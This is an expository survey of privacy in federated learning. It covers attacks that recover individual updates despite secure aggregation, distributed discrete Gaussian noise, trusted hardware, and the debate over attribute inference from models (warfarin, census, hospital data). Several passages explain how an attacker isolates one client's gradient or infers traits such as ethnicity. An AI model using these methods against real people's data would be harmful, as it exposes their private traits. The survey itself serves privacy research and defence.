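Secure aggregation hides the individual messages but does not limit what their sum reveals. *Secure Summation via Subset Sums* (2019) gives an example in which two clients each hold one positive number, 1 and 2. The server can work out both numbers from the summed gradients of two rounds. For instance, suppose a model predicts $wx$ from the number $x$, the correct outcome is 1 for both clients, and the loss is half the squared error. Each client's gradient is then $wx^2 - x$, so the summed gradient is −3 in a round with $w = 0$ and 2 in a round with $w = 1$. The two numbers therefore add up to 3 and their squares add up to 5, which means they must be 1 and 2.

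With more clients, the server can compare rounds in which different clients took part. If Ana and Ben's updates add up to 10, Ana and Carla's to 14, and Ben and Carla's to 12, and the updates barely change between rounds, then Ana's is 6, Ben's is 4 and Carla's is 8. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) uses this idea to infer traits of one client's data, and improves it for membership inference. The attacker's classifier takes a few weighted sums of the update's entries as inputs, and separating out only those sums gave more accurate results than separating out the whole update.

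The other clients' updates partly hide each client's contribution, and *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) measures how much privacy this provides. It also notes that relying on those updates alone can fail to give differential privacy. The definition has to hold against an attacker who knows every other client's data and can subtract their updates from the sum.

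A dishonest server can get around even a perfectly secure aggregation protocol, however many clients take part, by sending them different models, as Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*. For example, a network whose units are all switched off produces a gradient of zero. If the server sends such a network to every client except Ana, the sum of the gradients is Ana's gradient. Noise shares from the other clients would still protect Ana, since the guarantee holds whatever their updates are, but noise that the server was supposed to add would not.

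Google trained its Gboard keyboard models with secure aggregation. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the phones round their updates to whole numbers, the protocol adds them up, and the server adds noise to the sum. This hides individual updates from a server that follows the protocol but inspects what it receives. Users must still trust the server to send everyone the same model, to add the noise and not to keep the exact sum.

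### Noise in whole numbers

*The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) describes how clients can add the noise themselves. Each client clips its update and divides it by a small grid step. It then applies a random rotation, shared by all clients, which spreads the update evenly over its entries so that no entry is large enough to wrap around. It rounds each entry at random to a neighbouring whole number, so 42.3 becomes 43 with a probability of 30% and 42 otherwise. Finally, it adds whole-number noise and sends the result through secure aggregation. The server reverses the rotation and the scaling on the sum.

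If clients instead added ordinary Gaussian noise and then rounded, the privacy proof for Gaussian noise wouldn't apply. A trusted server can round a noisy sum without weakening privacy, because the rounding is post-processing. But when 1,000 clients each round their noisy numbers, the server receives a sum of rounded values, which can't be computed from the exact noisy sum.

The discrete Gaussian distribution avoids this problem. It gives each whole number $k$ a probability proportional to $e^{-k^2/2s^2}$, where $s$ sets the spread. It gives the same form of privacy guarantee as ordinary Gaussian noise, but the sum of two discrete Gaussians is not exactly a discrete Gaussian. Kairouz and colleagues proved that the difference is tiny. If both have $s^2 = 3$, no probability in the sum differs from that of a discrete Gaussian by more than about one part in a trillion. So with $n$ honest clients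 who each add noise $\sigma$, the guarantee is close to that of one Gaussian release with $\mu = S/(\sqrt{n}\,\sigma)$.

A finer grid reduces rounding error but makes the sum more likely to wrap around. Suppose the model has a million parameters and each message uses 16 bits per parameter, so that $m$ is 65,536. With a grid step of $S/1000$, rounding can lengthen an update by about 12%, and the noise has to grow by the same proportion. Halving the step reduces the increase to 3%. But the noise in the sum then has a standard deviation of about 7,700 steps, and the sum wraps around beyond 32,768. This gives about 20 of the million parameters a huge error in each round. Using more bits would solve both problems but make the messages longer.

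In tests on estimating an average, 16 bits per number were enough to nearly match central noise. The method also performed well in federated training on handwritten characters and Stack Overflow posts. However, the $\varepsilon$ reported for the training runs relies on random sampling of clients. The server does this sampling, so the reported $\varepsilon$ is too low as a limit on what the server can learn.

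### Dropouts and colluding clients

When a client drops out, its share of the noise is missing. If 100 of the 1,000 clients drop out, the noise in the sum falls by 5% and $\varepsilon$ rises from 1 to about 1.06. If 500 drop out, $\varepsilon$ is about 1.5. To allow for up to 100 dropouts, every client can add 5.4% more noise from the start.

A client that colludes with the server has the same effect, because it can reveal its update and its noise for the server to subtract. The $n$ in the formula for $\mu$ must therefore count only trustworthy clients. If 999 of the 1,000 clients collude, or if the server invents 999 fake ones, only the last client's own small share of the noise protects it. With distributed noise, clients must trust the cryptography and also trust that enough of the other clients are real and honest. Some earlier designs gave all clients a shared secret from which each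 generated the same noise. Kairouz and colleagues point out that a single curious client could then break the guarantee, since it would know all the noise.

Even without colluding, a client can subtract its own noise from the published sum. Heikkilä (2024), in *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, notes that the noise from the other $N-1$ clients must therefore be sufficient on its own. The extra noise this requires is negligible with 1,000 phones. With 20 hospitals, the noise in the sum must increase by 2.6%, and with two, each hospital must add as much noise as under local differential privacy.

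Clients can also cancel noise without a server. *Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm in which each pair of neighbouring clients shares a secret. One client adds Gaussian noise generated from the secret, the other subtracts the same noise, and each adds a little independent noise. The paired noise cancels when clients average their models. It works with ordinary decimal numbers, but it hides an update less completely than a uniform mask does, and it does not protect against an attacker who knows the secrets.

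### Several local steps before each message

With record-level privacy, one record can influence several noisy local steps before its hospital sends an update. Under earlier analyses, hospitals therefore had to either take a single step per round or count only their own noise toward the privacy guarantee.

Heikkilä's analysis counts the noise from all the hospitals at every local step. It considers a hypothetical server that receives the noisy sum of the hospitals' gradients after each step, and it uses ordinary composition to add up the privacy losses. The real server receives only the total over all the steps, which anyone could compute from those sums, so the same guarantee holds by post-processing. With $N$ hospitals, each needs only $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the noise standard deviation it would need alone.

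In tests with a limited number of rounds and the same privacy budget, taking many local steps rather than a single step raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points on images of clothing with ten clients. The gain was about 4 points on CIFAR-10 photographs and on census income data from 51 clients. The experiments assumed an ideal aggregator instead of running a real cryptographic protocol.

The proof has a gap because it treats the hospital's model before each local step as a fixed outside value. That model already reflects the record in question, and only the hospital's own share of the noise hides the record's effect on it. If the record changes the model in the first step, the gradients of all the hospital's other records can change in the next one, and together these changes can move the sum by much more than one clipped gradient. Counting only the hospital's own noise gives a safe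 $\varepsilon$. For ten hospitals that take ten local steps in one round, that $\varepsilon$ is about 3.6, while the analysis gives 1. The true value probably lies between the two for ordinary models, which change little in a single step.

### Reconstructing images from noisy gradients

Local noise should also stop an attacker who intercepts one client's message from reconstructing that client's data. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, tested this on a small image network and handwritten digits. They used the common attack that adjusts a trial image to bring its gradient closer to the intercepted one, and measured success by structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images.

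Without protection, the score came close to 1 and the digit was recognisable. With DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 8$, the attack produced only noise. With PDP-SGD, the reconstructions were practically identical to those without any defence.

PDP-SGD replaces the noise with a penalty in the loss function, $\kappa\sum_i \theta_i^2x_i^2$, where $\theta_i$ is a parameter, $x_i$ is its input and $\kappa$ is a constant, 0.0001 in this test. The penalty contains no randomness, so the same record always gives the same gradient. A different record usually gives a different one, so the message has no differential privacy guarantee at any finite $\varepsilon$. This explains why the attack succeeded, which puzzled Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues, who describe PDP-SGD as formally private.

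*LaDP-FL* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2026) cut local noise by 46% on average, but it has a similar flaw. Clients add noise only to layers whose weights are large enough, and send the other layers without noise. Reconstruction attacks largely failed, but the threat model assumed that the attacker was a curious client working from the shared model and that the server was fully trusted.

The success of DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 8$ is also limited evidence. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues attacked single gradients from one centrally trained model and chose starting weights that let the attack work. They report that such attacks often fail on larger or colour images even without noise. Reconstruction is harder than membership inference. The noise vector may be far longer than the gradient and ruin the image, but an attacker who already has a candidate record only has to deal with the noise in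 one direction.

### Trusted hardware

Distributed noise is hard to combine with the correlated noise that Google uses for Gboard. To cancel half of the last round's noise, someone has to know that noise, which was the sum of shares from thousands of phones that may now be offline. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes cryptographic distributed privacy as fragile and resource-intensive, and points to trusted execution environments as an alternative. These are isolated areas of a processor that keep a program's memory hidden from the machine's operator and can prove to outsiders which program is running.

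Google used such hardware for usage statistics in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025). The training system that Daly and colleagues presented in 2026 extends it to model training in several steps:

1. Google publishes the training program and the software that runs it in a public log.
2. Before uploading, a phone checks that the log contains the key service's software and the policy stating which programs may use the data.
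3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties it to that policy and uploads it.
4. The key service, which also runs in trusted hardware, gives the decryption key only to a program that the policy allows.
5. The program trains the model, adds the noise and releases only the results.

Outside experts can read the program and check how it adds noise. An example policy in the paper caps the privacy loss $\rho$ at 0.58, or an $\varepsilon$ of about 7.1 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. In Google's older system, users could, with effort, inspect the software on their phones but could not check what the server did.

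The system also handles crashes without weakening the guarantee. Suppose a program releases a model every ten rounds and fails in round 206. It may restart from the state it saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because repeating round 200 would release a second model with fresh noise. An attacker could then average the two models to reduce the noise.

Users no longer need to trust the server's operator, but they have to trust the chip makers, AMD and Intel, and rely on someone reading the published code. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known security limitations. Information can also leak through side channels, such as the timing of a computation. A failure would be more serious than in the older system, because the phones upload their training data and not just model updates. The key service makes only a best effort to enforce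 the expiry date on decryption keys. So far, Google has used the system for models of up to 10 million parameters.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's view

In June 2025, the European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, published its view of federated learning jointly with the Spanish data protection agency. The EDPS welcomes that raw data stays with each participant, which limits sharing and makes a breach of all the data at once very unlikely. It considers reconstructing training data from updates difficult, and in most cases perhaps impossible. It still wants the responsible organisation to assess the risk from both the updates and the finished model at the start of each project. If someone could recover personal data from either, the organisation must add safeguards.

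The publication lists encryption, secure aggregation, trusted hardware and differential privacy as possible safeguards and stresses that none is enough alone. It describes the technology and is not a formal policy position. It gives no value for $\varepsilon$ and does not discuss who should add the noise, although this determines whether the server receives exact updates, noisy updates or only a sum. The main advantage it describes, that raw data stays on the device, does not apply to Google's newer system, which sends the data off the phone in encrypted form.

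## What the guarantee implies for attribute inference

The guarantee limits how much one person's data can change the released model, but not how much someone can learn about that person from the model. This is true whether the server, the phones or a program in trusted hardware adds the noise. It matters most for attribute inference, because a useful medical model captures how traits go together in a population. Anyone who has the model can use those patterns to infer another trait of a person whose other traits are known.

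### Smoking and heart disease

In their 2006 paper, Dwork and colleagues considered a person who smokes. An observer who sees the person smoking, but knows of no link between smoking and heart disease, has no particular reason to expect heart disease. If the observer learns from a database that the two are correlated, the observer can better guess whether the person has heart disease. Dwork and colleagues argued that this improvement should not count as a violation of privacy.

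Suppose Ana's clinic has 10,000 patients, of whom 3,000 smoke. Heart disease affects 600 of the smokers and 700 of the others. Ana's employer knows that she smokes, but knows the frequency of the disease only among all patients, and so puts her risk at 13%. The clinic then publishes the number of smokers and the number of smokers with heart disease, each with Laplace noise at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, for a total of 1. The noise shifts the rate among smokers by about 0.1 percentage points, and the employer's estimate rises to about 20%.

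Ana does have heart disease. If she had withheld her record, the clinic would have counted 599 cases among 2,999 smokers, or 19.97%. Her record therefore accounts for 0.03 points of the 7-point rise, and the other patients' records account for the rest. Differential privacy limits the effect of Ana's record but not the combined effect of the other patients' records, because that combined effect is the medical finding.

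Under an older definition in statistics, all 7 points would count as disclosure. Templ, Thees and Müller (2026), in *RAPID*, quote Tore Dalenius, who wrote in 1977 that a disclosure occurs whenever a release makes it possible to determine a value more accurately than without it. By that standard, the clinic discloses something about every smoker, including those who were never its patients. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* criticises such before-and-after comparisons because they treat general knowledge, such as the fact that smoking causes cancer, as a privacy violation.

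### Why no useful release meets Dalenius's standard

Cynthia Dwork argued in 2006 that no useful data release can prevent every new inference about a person. In her example, an attacker knows that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, but does not know that average. If a statistical agency then publishes the average heights of women by nationality, the attacker can work out Gross's height, even if she is not in the agency's database.

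The general argument works like the masks in secure aggregation. A useful release must contain something its readers could not have predicted, say a number between 0 and 99 that turns out to be 49. Suppose a person's secret is 12, and the attacker already has the sum of the secret and the unpublished number modulo 100, which is 61. Before the release, this hint is useless because every secret is equally consistent with it. After the release, the attacker subtracts 49 and gets 12. An attacker with the right hint can do this to anyone, however the agency protects its records, as long as the release is informative.

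The hint in this proof is contrived, but an ordinary one is enough for the smoking example. Templ and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Dwork and Moni Naor for the point that, in practice, an agency could eliminate such inferences only by destroying every meaningful relationship between sensitive and non-sensitive traits. Differential privacy does not try to prevent these inferences. The average height barely depends on any one woman, so the agency can publish the average with a strong guarantee, and Gross is equally exposed whether or not she is in the database.

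### The warfarin dispute

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, tested a model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Too little risks a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Researchers had published a linear model that predicts the dose from age, height, weight, race, other medicines and genes. Fredrikson and colleagues trained models of this kind on 2,644 patients and held back 853 others for comparison.

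Fredrikson and colleagues' attack uses a model that predicts warfarin doses to infer which type of the VKORC1 gene a patient has. Suppose the attacker knows a patient's age, race, height, weight and stable warfarin dose, 22 mg a week. The attacker enters the known traits with each possible VKORC1 type in turn, and the model predicts 40 mg for the first type, 30 mg for the second and 21 mg for the third. The third type fits best, but the attacker also accounts for how common each type is before picking the most probable one. They show that no other method using the same information makes fewer mistakes on average.

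The attack predicted genetic markers with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 36% for guessing from how common each variant is. Accuracy was only 4 percentage points higher for patients in the training data than for those held back. So most of the 22-point gain came from the relationship between genes and dose, which the model had learned from the training patients as a group.

Fredrikson and colleagues then trained private versions. At an $\varepsilon$ of 1 or less, the attack could no longer predict the markers accurately. But in simulated clinical trials with an $\varepsilon$ of 5 or less, dosing patients with the private models raised the risk of death or other bad outcomes by up to 26% compared with the standard fixed starting dose. They concluded that no value of $\varepsilon$ gave both privacy and acceptable care.

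Both results occurred because, with a few thousand patients and a small $\varepsilon$, the noise obscured the link between genes and dose, so neither the doctor nor the attacker could use it. The genetic markers were protected because the model was poor. With enough patients, a model trained with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 would preserve the link, so the doses would be right and the attack would work again on patients, whether or not they were in the training data.

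Frank McSherry, an author of the 2006 paper, defended statistical inference in a 2016 blog post titled "Statistical inference considered harmful". OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography*, a reading list for a Harvard course, lists it as a response to inference attacks on machine learning. Ten researchers defended statistical inference at greater length in a debate about the US census. Critics of the Census Bureau's new method had predicted the ethnicity of 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. Their predictions were as accurate with the differentially private census figures as with the older ones, and they took this as evidence that the new method might not protect privacy.

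Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) reply in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* with the example of Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker. Research completed before he was born lets anyone conclude that he has a raised risk of cancer. They argue that this inference does not violate his privacy, because "to conclude otherwise is to define science to be a privacy attack." They add that a prediction of ethnicity changes when the voter moves house or takes a new surname, so it describes a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, not the voter. In their view, the accurate predictions showed that the private figures were still useful.

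Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, apply the same reasoning to warfarin. They replace the 36% baseline with the attack's accuracy on the patients held back from training, which by their reading cuts the gain from 22 points to 3. They conclude that Fredrikson and colleagues misjudged the model's risk. The 36% baseline is also weak because VKORC1 variants are much more common in some populations than in others, so an attacker who knows a patient's ancestry can beat it without any model.

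### Harm to people outside the data

The reply settles what the patients risked by contributing, but not whether publishing the model harmed anyone. In *Personal privacy vs population privacy*, Cormode (2011) built classifiers from differentially private data that could accurately infer private attributes. In an example from the lecture slides *Differential Privacy and Data Analysis*, an insurer that knows Alice smokes reads a study linking smoking to lung cancer and raises her premium. According to the slides, this is a problem for Alice even if she was not in the study.

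Jayaraman and Evans, in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, agree with Cormode that a more accurate inference about a person is a privacy risk whether or not the person's record was in the training data. They also object to calling such inferences science, arguing that the name fits only if the attacker already knows the whole distribution of traits in the population. For an attacker with little data, the model itself may be the best source of that distribution. For example, a hospital's model may be the only place where a link between a prescription and a rare diagnosis is visible.

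Both sides accept that differential privacy leaves population patterns in place, but they disagree about whether the word "privacy" should cover inferences drawn from those patterns. This matters because the remedies differ. Adding noise or letting Ana withdraw her record protects against inferences that depend on her record, but not against an insurer who knows that smokers get ill more often. A society can respond to the insurer by restricting who may use the model or forbidding insurers to act on its predictions. Templ and colleagues cite a 2021 proposal along these lines, under which estimating sensitive facts about a person against their will violates privacy if it leads to different treatment that affects their wellbeing or freedom. Fredrikson and colleagues themselves suggested that restricting access may be the best answer where privacy and usefulness conflict.

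### Relatives in the same database

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala pointed out in 2011 that correlated records cause a problem that the smoking example does not show. Suppose Ben lives with nine relatives, and a disease is so contagious that either all ten have it or none do. A clinic publishes the number of cases at their address with Laplace noise at $\varepsilon = 1$. The true count is 0 or 10, so an attacker who sees a published figure above 5 concludes that Ben is infected. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, the attacker is right 99.7% of the time, although an $\varepsilon$ of 1 limits any attempt to detect whether one record is present to 73.1% accuracy.

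The clinic has still kept its promise. Without Ben's record, the count would have been 0 or 9, and the attacker would have been right 99.4% of the time. Ben's record added 0.3 percentage points to that accuracy, and the attacker learned the rest from his relatives' records.

The argument that inference is science is weaker here, because the published count reveals only a fact about ten particular people and nothing general about the disease. According to Francis and Wagner, a dataset cannot violate the privacy of people who are not in it and who are independent of the people in it. Ben is not independent of his family, so this does not cover him. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2017) analyses how much protection against inference remains in such cases.

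A larger privacy unit solves the problem for households. If the clinic protects all ten records together at $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise has a scale of 10, and the same attacker is right only 70% of the time. But the clinic has to know which records belong together, and no unit covers every link. Genetic data, for example, connects people with distant cousins.

### Attribute advantage

Two of the researchers behind the warfarin attack, Fredrikson and Somesh Jha, later helped to define a measure that isolates the effect of contributing. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, compare how often the same attack succeeds on people in the training data and on other people from the same population:

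$$\text{attribute advantage} = \Pr[\text{correct guess} \mid \text{in the data}] - \Pr[\text{correct guess} \mid \text{not in the data}] .$$

In the warfarin study this is the 4-point difference, not the 22-point gain.

Differential privacy limits the advantage, and the reason is short. For a given person, some set of possible models leads the attacker to the correct guess. Replacing that person's record with someone else's can change the probability of this set only as much as the guarantee allows. For a replacement guarantee with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the largest possible change is

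$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} ,$$

which is 46 points at $\varepsilon = 1$ with a tiny $\delta$. For Gaussian noise it is $2\Phi(\mu/2)-1$, where $\mu$ is the sensitivity divided by the noise's standard deviation. The earlier run of 125 rounds had an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a $\mu$ of 0.268. If that $\mu$ covers replacement, the advantage is at most 10.7 points, less than a quarter of what $\varepsilon$ alone suggests.

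An attack can succeed often and still have an advantage of 0. If a model lets an attacker correctly guess the diagnoses of 90% of smokers, and the attack works equally well on smokers who never visited the clinic, the advantage is 0. Jayaraman and Evans therefore use a different measure, the gap between guessing with the model and guessing without it. No value of $\varepsilon$ limits that gap, since the attacker may learn any pattern in the population from the model, and they found in experiments that private training did not remove this risk.

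### The limit on any attribute attack

The attribute advantage is a difference between two accuracies, so it does not tell patients how likely an attacker is to guess their traits correctly. Kulynych and colleagues give a limit on the success rate itself:

$$\text{success} \le 1 - f(\text{baseline}) ,$$

where $f$ is the trade-off function, the lowest false negative rate at each false positive rate. The attacker knows the training algorithm, every record except the target's, and the probability of each possible value of the target's record. The baseline is the success rate of the attacker's best guess before seeing the model. The same formula covers the reconstruction of whole records, and also singling out, in which the attacker finds a description that fits only the target.

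The proof has four steps:

1. Take any set of outputs and treat "the output is in this set" as a test for a record's presence. The false positive rate is the probability $p'$ of the set when the record is absent. The false negative rate is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability when the record is present. By the definition of the trade-off function, $1-p \ge f(p')$, so $p \le 1-f(p')$.
2. For each possible record $z$ of the target, choose the set of models from which the attacker guesses $z$'s trait correctly. The success rate for $z$ is then at most $1-f(r_z)$, where $r_z$ is the chance that a model trained without $z$ happens to lead to the right guess.
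3. Average over the possible records. The curve $1-f$ bends downwards, so the average of its values is at most its value at the average of the $r_z$.
4. A model trained without the target contains nothing about the target that the attacker did not already know. Guesses based on it are therefore right no more often than the baseline. Since $1-f$ never falls as the baseline grows, the limit follows.

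For Gaussian noise, the limit becomes

$$\text{success} \le \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\text{baseline})+\mu\right) .$$

The formula converts the baseline into a position on the normal curve, adds $\mu$ and converts the result back. With $\mu = 0.268$, a baseline of 50% corresponds to position 0, and $\Phi(0.268)$ is 60.6%. A baseline of 1% corresponds to −2.33, and adding 0.268 gives −2.06, or 2.0%. Baselines below 50% arise when a trait has more than two possible values. For example, an attacker guessing among 100 equally likely home towns starts at 1%.

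| Baseline | $\mu = 0.268$ | $\mu = 1$ | $\mu = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.2% | 75% |
| 50% | 60.6% | 84.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 93.9% | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

Under an add/remove guarantee, an attack can reach the 60.6%. Suppose a yes/no trait determines the direction of a record's clipped gradient, so that a yes moves the noisy sum up by the full sensitivity and a no moves it down by the same amount. The attacker subtracts everyone else's contribution, guesses the trait from the sign of what remains, and is correct with probability $\Phi(\mu)$. Under a replacement guarantee with the same $\mu$, the gradients for yes and no can be at most half as far apart, and Kulynych and colleagues prove a tighter limit for yes/no traits, which is 55.3% at even odds.

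### The baseline already contains the population pattern

Step 4 of the proof holds only for an attacker who already knows every other record. An outsider can learn from a model trained without Ana that smokers have more heart disease, and so make a better guess about her. An attacker who has the other 9,999 records learns nothing from that model, because they can compute the smokers' rate directly. The baseline in the formula must therefore include every pattern an attacker could find in the other records.

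The warfarin study shows how much the choice of baseline matters. An outsider who guesses a genetic marker from the frequency of each variant is right 36% of the time. Someone who holds all the other patients' records can train a model to predict the marker directly, and in the study such a model was right about 63% of the time. At $\mu = 0.268$, the formula gives a limit of 73% for the 63% baseline, but only 46% for the outsider's 36%. The study's attack reached 58% on an ordinary model. An attack on an accurate private model could do about as well, exceeding the supposed limit of 46% without any failure of differential privacy.

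The 73% limit also holds for the outsider, because an attacker who knows less cannot do better than one who knows everything else. But it gives the patient little reassurance, since the outsider may still go from 36% to 58% using the population pattern alone. The limit is even less useful to Ben and his family, because an attacker who knows that all nine relatives are infected starts from a baseline of nearly 100%, and the guarantee has almost nothing left to limit.

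Kulynych and colleagues suggest that organisations choose a baseline to match a realistic threat. An organisation assessing the risk that a model reveals a patient's HIV status might consider a marketer who guesses from the overall prevalence, or a journalist who also knows the patient's demographics. Either baseline is safe only if the other records would not improve the guess. If a listed medicine is strong evidence of HIV, the marketer will learn that from the model, and the prevalence is too low a baseline. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could make its risk look small by picking a low baseline, and they ask for a transparent justification of the choice. An organisation can avoid the choice by reporting the largest increase in the attacker's success rate across all baselines. For Gaussian noise, this is again $2\Phi(\mu/2)-1$, or 10.7 points at $\mu = 0.268$.

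### Setting noise by risk

An engineer can also choose the largest acceptable increase in an attacker's success and use the limit to find the least noise that keeps within it. Kulynych and colleagues did this when fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They allowed an increase of at most 15 percentage points at any baseline. An older analysis based on Rényi accounting required so much noise that the model's accuracy was only 52%, barely better than chance. The new analysis required about 20% less noise and gave 70% accuracy.

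The gain was smaller for an image classifier, whose accuracy rose from 65% to 68% with an allowed increase of 25 points in attack success. For a database that answers each question with Laplace noise at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, if an attacker with a 10% baseline may gain at most 20 points, standard accounting in $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ allows 5 questions and the new method allows 15. These improvements do not weaken the promised privacy, because the older methods overstated the risk under the same noise.

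For the state-level figures of the 2020 US census, the worst-case increase in an attacker's success rate is at least 99 percentage points when computed from $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ alone, 73 from an analysis based on Rényi divergence, and 52 from the trade-off function. Even a 52-point increase could take an attacker who knows everyone else's record from 24% to 76%, although few real attackers know that much.

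Kulynych and colleagues also report an increase below 0.001 percentage points for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. This is less reassuring than it looks because their baseline is already 99.99%, the accuracy of calling everyone healthy, so even a release without noise could add at most 0.01 points. For a rare condition, a patient would learn more from the probability that an attacker is right when naming them as ill.

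On 4 June 2026 the US Commerce Department banned added noise in all Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis statistics. The order, which Desfontaines reproduces in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (2026), states that the department's primary goal is accurate and objective public information. In *An American privacy emergency* (2026), Cynthia Dwork and other researchers object that the permitted methods, mainly publishing coarser figures, will make the statistics less useful and can still let readers work out confidential answers by combining tables.

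## Attribute inference attacks on privately trained models

An attacker who guesses patients' ethnicity correctly 72% of the time may have learned nothing from the model. If 72% of the patients are not Hispanic, anyone can reach that accuracy by guessing "not Hispanic" for everyone. Attribute inference experiments therefore need an imputation baseline, which measures how well an attacker can guess the trait without the model.

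### Guessing with and without the model

In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Bargav Jayaraman and David Evans compared an attacker who had access to a trained model with a baseline that did not. They drew 50,000 records each from hospital records of 925,128 patients in Texas and census records of 1,676,013 Americans, and trained a small neural network on each sample. One network predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $90,000 a year. For the baseline, they trained a separate network on some complete records to predict the trait being inferred from a person's other traits. The attacker had the same complete records plus access to the trained model, so any extra success had to come from that access.

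Earlier attacks looked weak when measured by accuracy. Always answering "not Hispanic" and imputation were each right for 72% of the hospital patients. Three attacks that only queried the model were right for 58% to 64%, and the best attack, which combined the model's answers with imputation, was right for 74%. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), which proposes training on encoded records, likewise counts only what an attacker gains beyond population frequencies and ordinary imputation in its own tests.

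Average accuracy can still hide a serious risk, because an attacker looking for people from a minority only needs to be right about the people they name. Jayaraman and Evans therefore had the attacker pick, from 10,000 people in the training data, the 100 most likely to be Hispanic (28% of the patients) or Asian (6% of the people in the census data). They measured precision, the share of the 100 who had the trait.

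The black-box attacker, who can only send queries, fills in "Hispanic" for each candidate and checks how confident the model is in the patient's actual procedure. This attack alone had a precision of 0.28, the same as picking patients at random.

The white-box attacker can also see how the network's internal units respond to each input. The attacker sets ethnicity to Hispanic in all the complete records and runs them through the model. Some units respond more strongly to patients who really are Hispanic, because the rest of their record fits that entry better. The attacker picks the ten units that correlate best with the trait and scores each new candidate by the weighted average of those units' responses. The table shows the precision of imputation and of this attack, before and after private training with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

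| Trait | Complete records the attacker has | Imputation | White-box attack, ordinary model | White-box attack, $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 5,000 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Hispanic | 500 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Hispanic | 50 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Asian | 5,000 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Asian | 500 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Asian | 50 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

With 5,000 complete records, imputation alone did better than the white-box attack. Combining the two raised precision for Hispanic patients only from 0.62 to 0.64, which is within the variation between runs. With 500 or 50 records, access to the model made up for the smaller amount of data. It also helped attackers whose records came from a different population. Imputation trained on 5,000 patients from the smallest hospitals, where fewer patients are Hispanic, had a precision of 0.44, compared with 0.49 for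 the white-box attack.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the imputation baseline is erratic. With 50 records, imputation found Hispanic patients less often than random picking would. For Asian race, it did worse with 500 records than with 50. A better imputation method would narrow the gap, but the white-box attack's 0.47 is well above the 0.28 from random picking.

Some of the gain may also be unrelated to the training data. Averaging ten units is simpler than training a network from scratch, and simple methods often work better on 50 records. Even a network with random weights has units that correlate with ethnicity by chance. An attack on an untrained network would show how much of the gain comes from training the target model, but Jayaraman and Evans do not report one.

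### What private training changed

Private training barely weakened the attack on the hospital model, although it cut the share of new patients whose procedure the model predicted correctly from 46% to 30%. The attacker needs only units that respond to combinations of traits, not accurate predictions. In the warfarin study, the noise did stop the attack, but it also made the model useless to doctors.

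The income model's accuracy stayed at 86%, and the attack on it became slightly more precise. The ten most informative units had an average correlation with Asian race of 0.29 before private training and 0.38 after it. Jayaraman and Evans suggest that the noise may strengthen such correlations by accident. The increase in precision is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that private training makes attribute inference easier.

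These results are consistent with the formal limit on attribute advantage, which applies to the difference between people in the training data and everyone else. On the private models, the white-box attack had a precision of 0.49 for patients in the training data and 0.48 for other patients. In the census data, the figures were 0.88 and 0.89. The attacker's gain over imputation, 22 points with 50 records, was therefore about the same for people whose data was not used in training.

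Jayaraman and Evans also tried to protect the most exposed people by deleting their records. On average, they found 39 Hispanic patients to whom imputation gave a low probability of being Hispanic but the white-box attack gave very high scores. They removed these patients from the training data and retrained the model without noise. The attack still gave 23 of the 39 very high scores, and 11 other patients joined the exposed group. The attack's overall precision changed by no more than the usual variation.

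The other patients' records were enough to expose the 23 patients. The 16 who dropped out of the group may have benefited from the deletion, but some of them could also have fallen below the threshold by chance if the model had been retrained on the same data. The group is also less exposed than it sounds, because the attack gave equally high scores to about 37 patients whom imputation had correctly rated as unlikely to be Hispanic. It was therefore right about only half of the people it singled out.

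Later reviews reach similar conclusions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of differential privacy in cryptographic joint training, reports that black-box attacks rarely reveal more than the attacker could infer from prior knowledge. It also warns that a model may learn more than its task requires. For example, a model trained to predict age from profile photos may learn features that reveal race.

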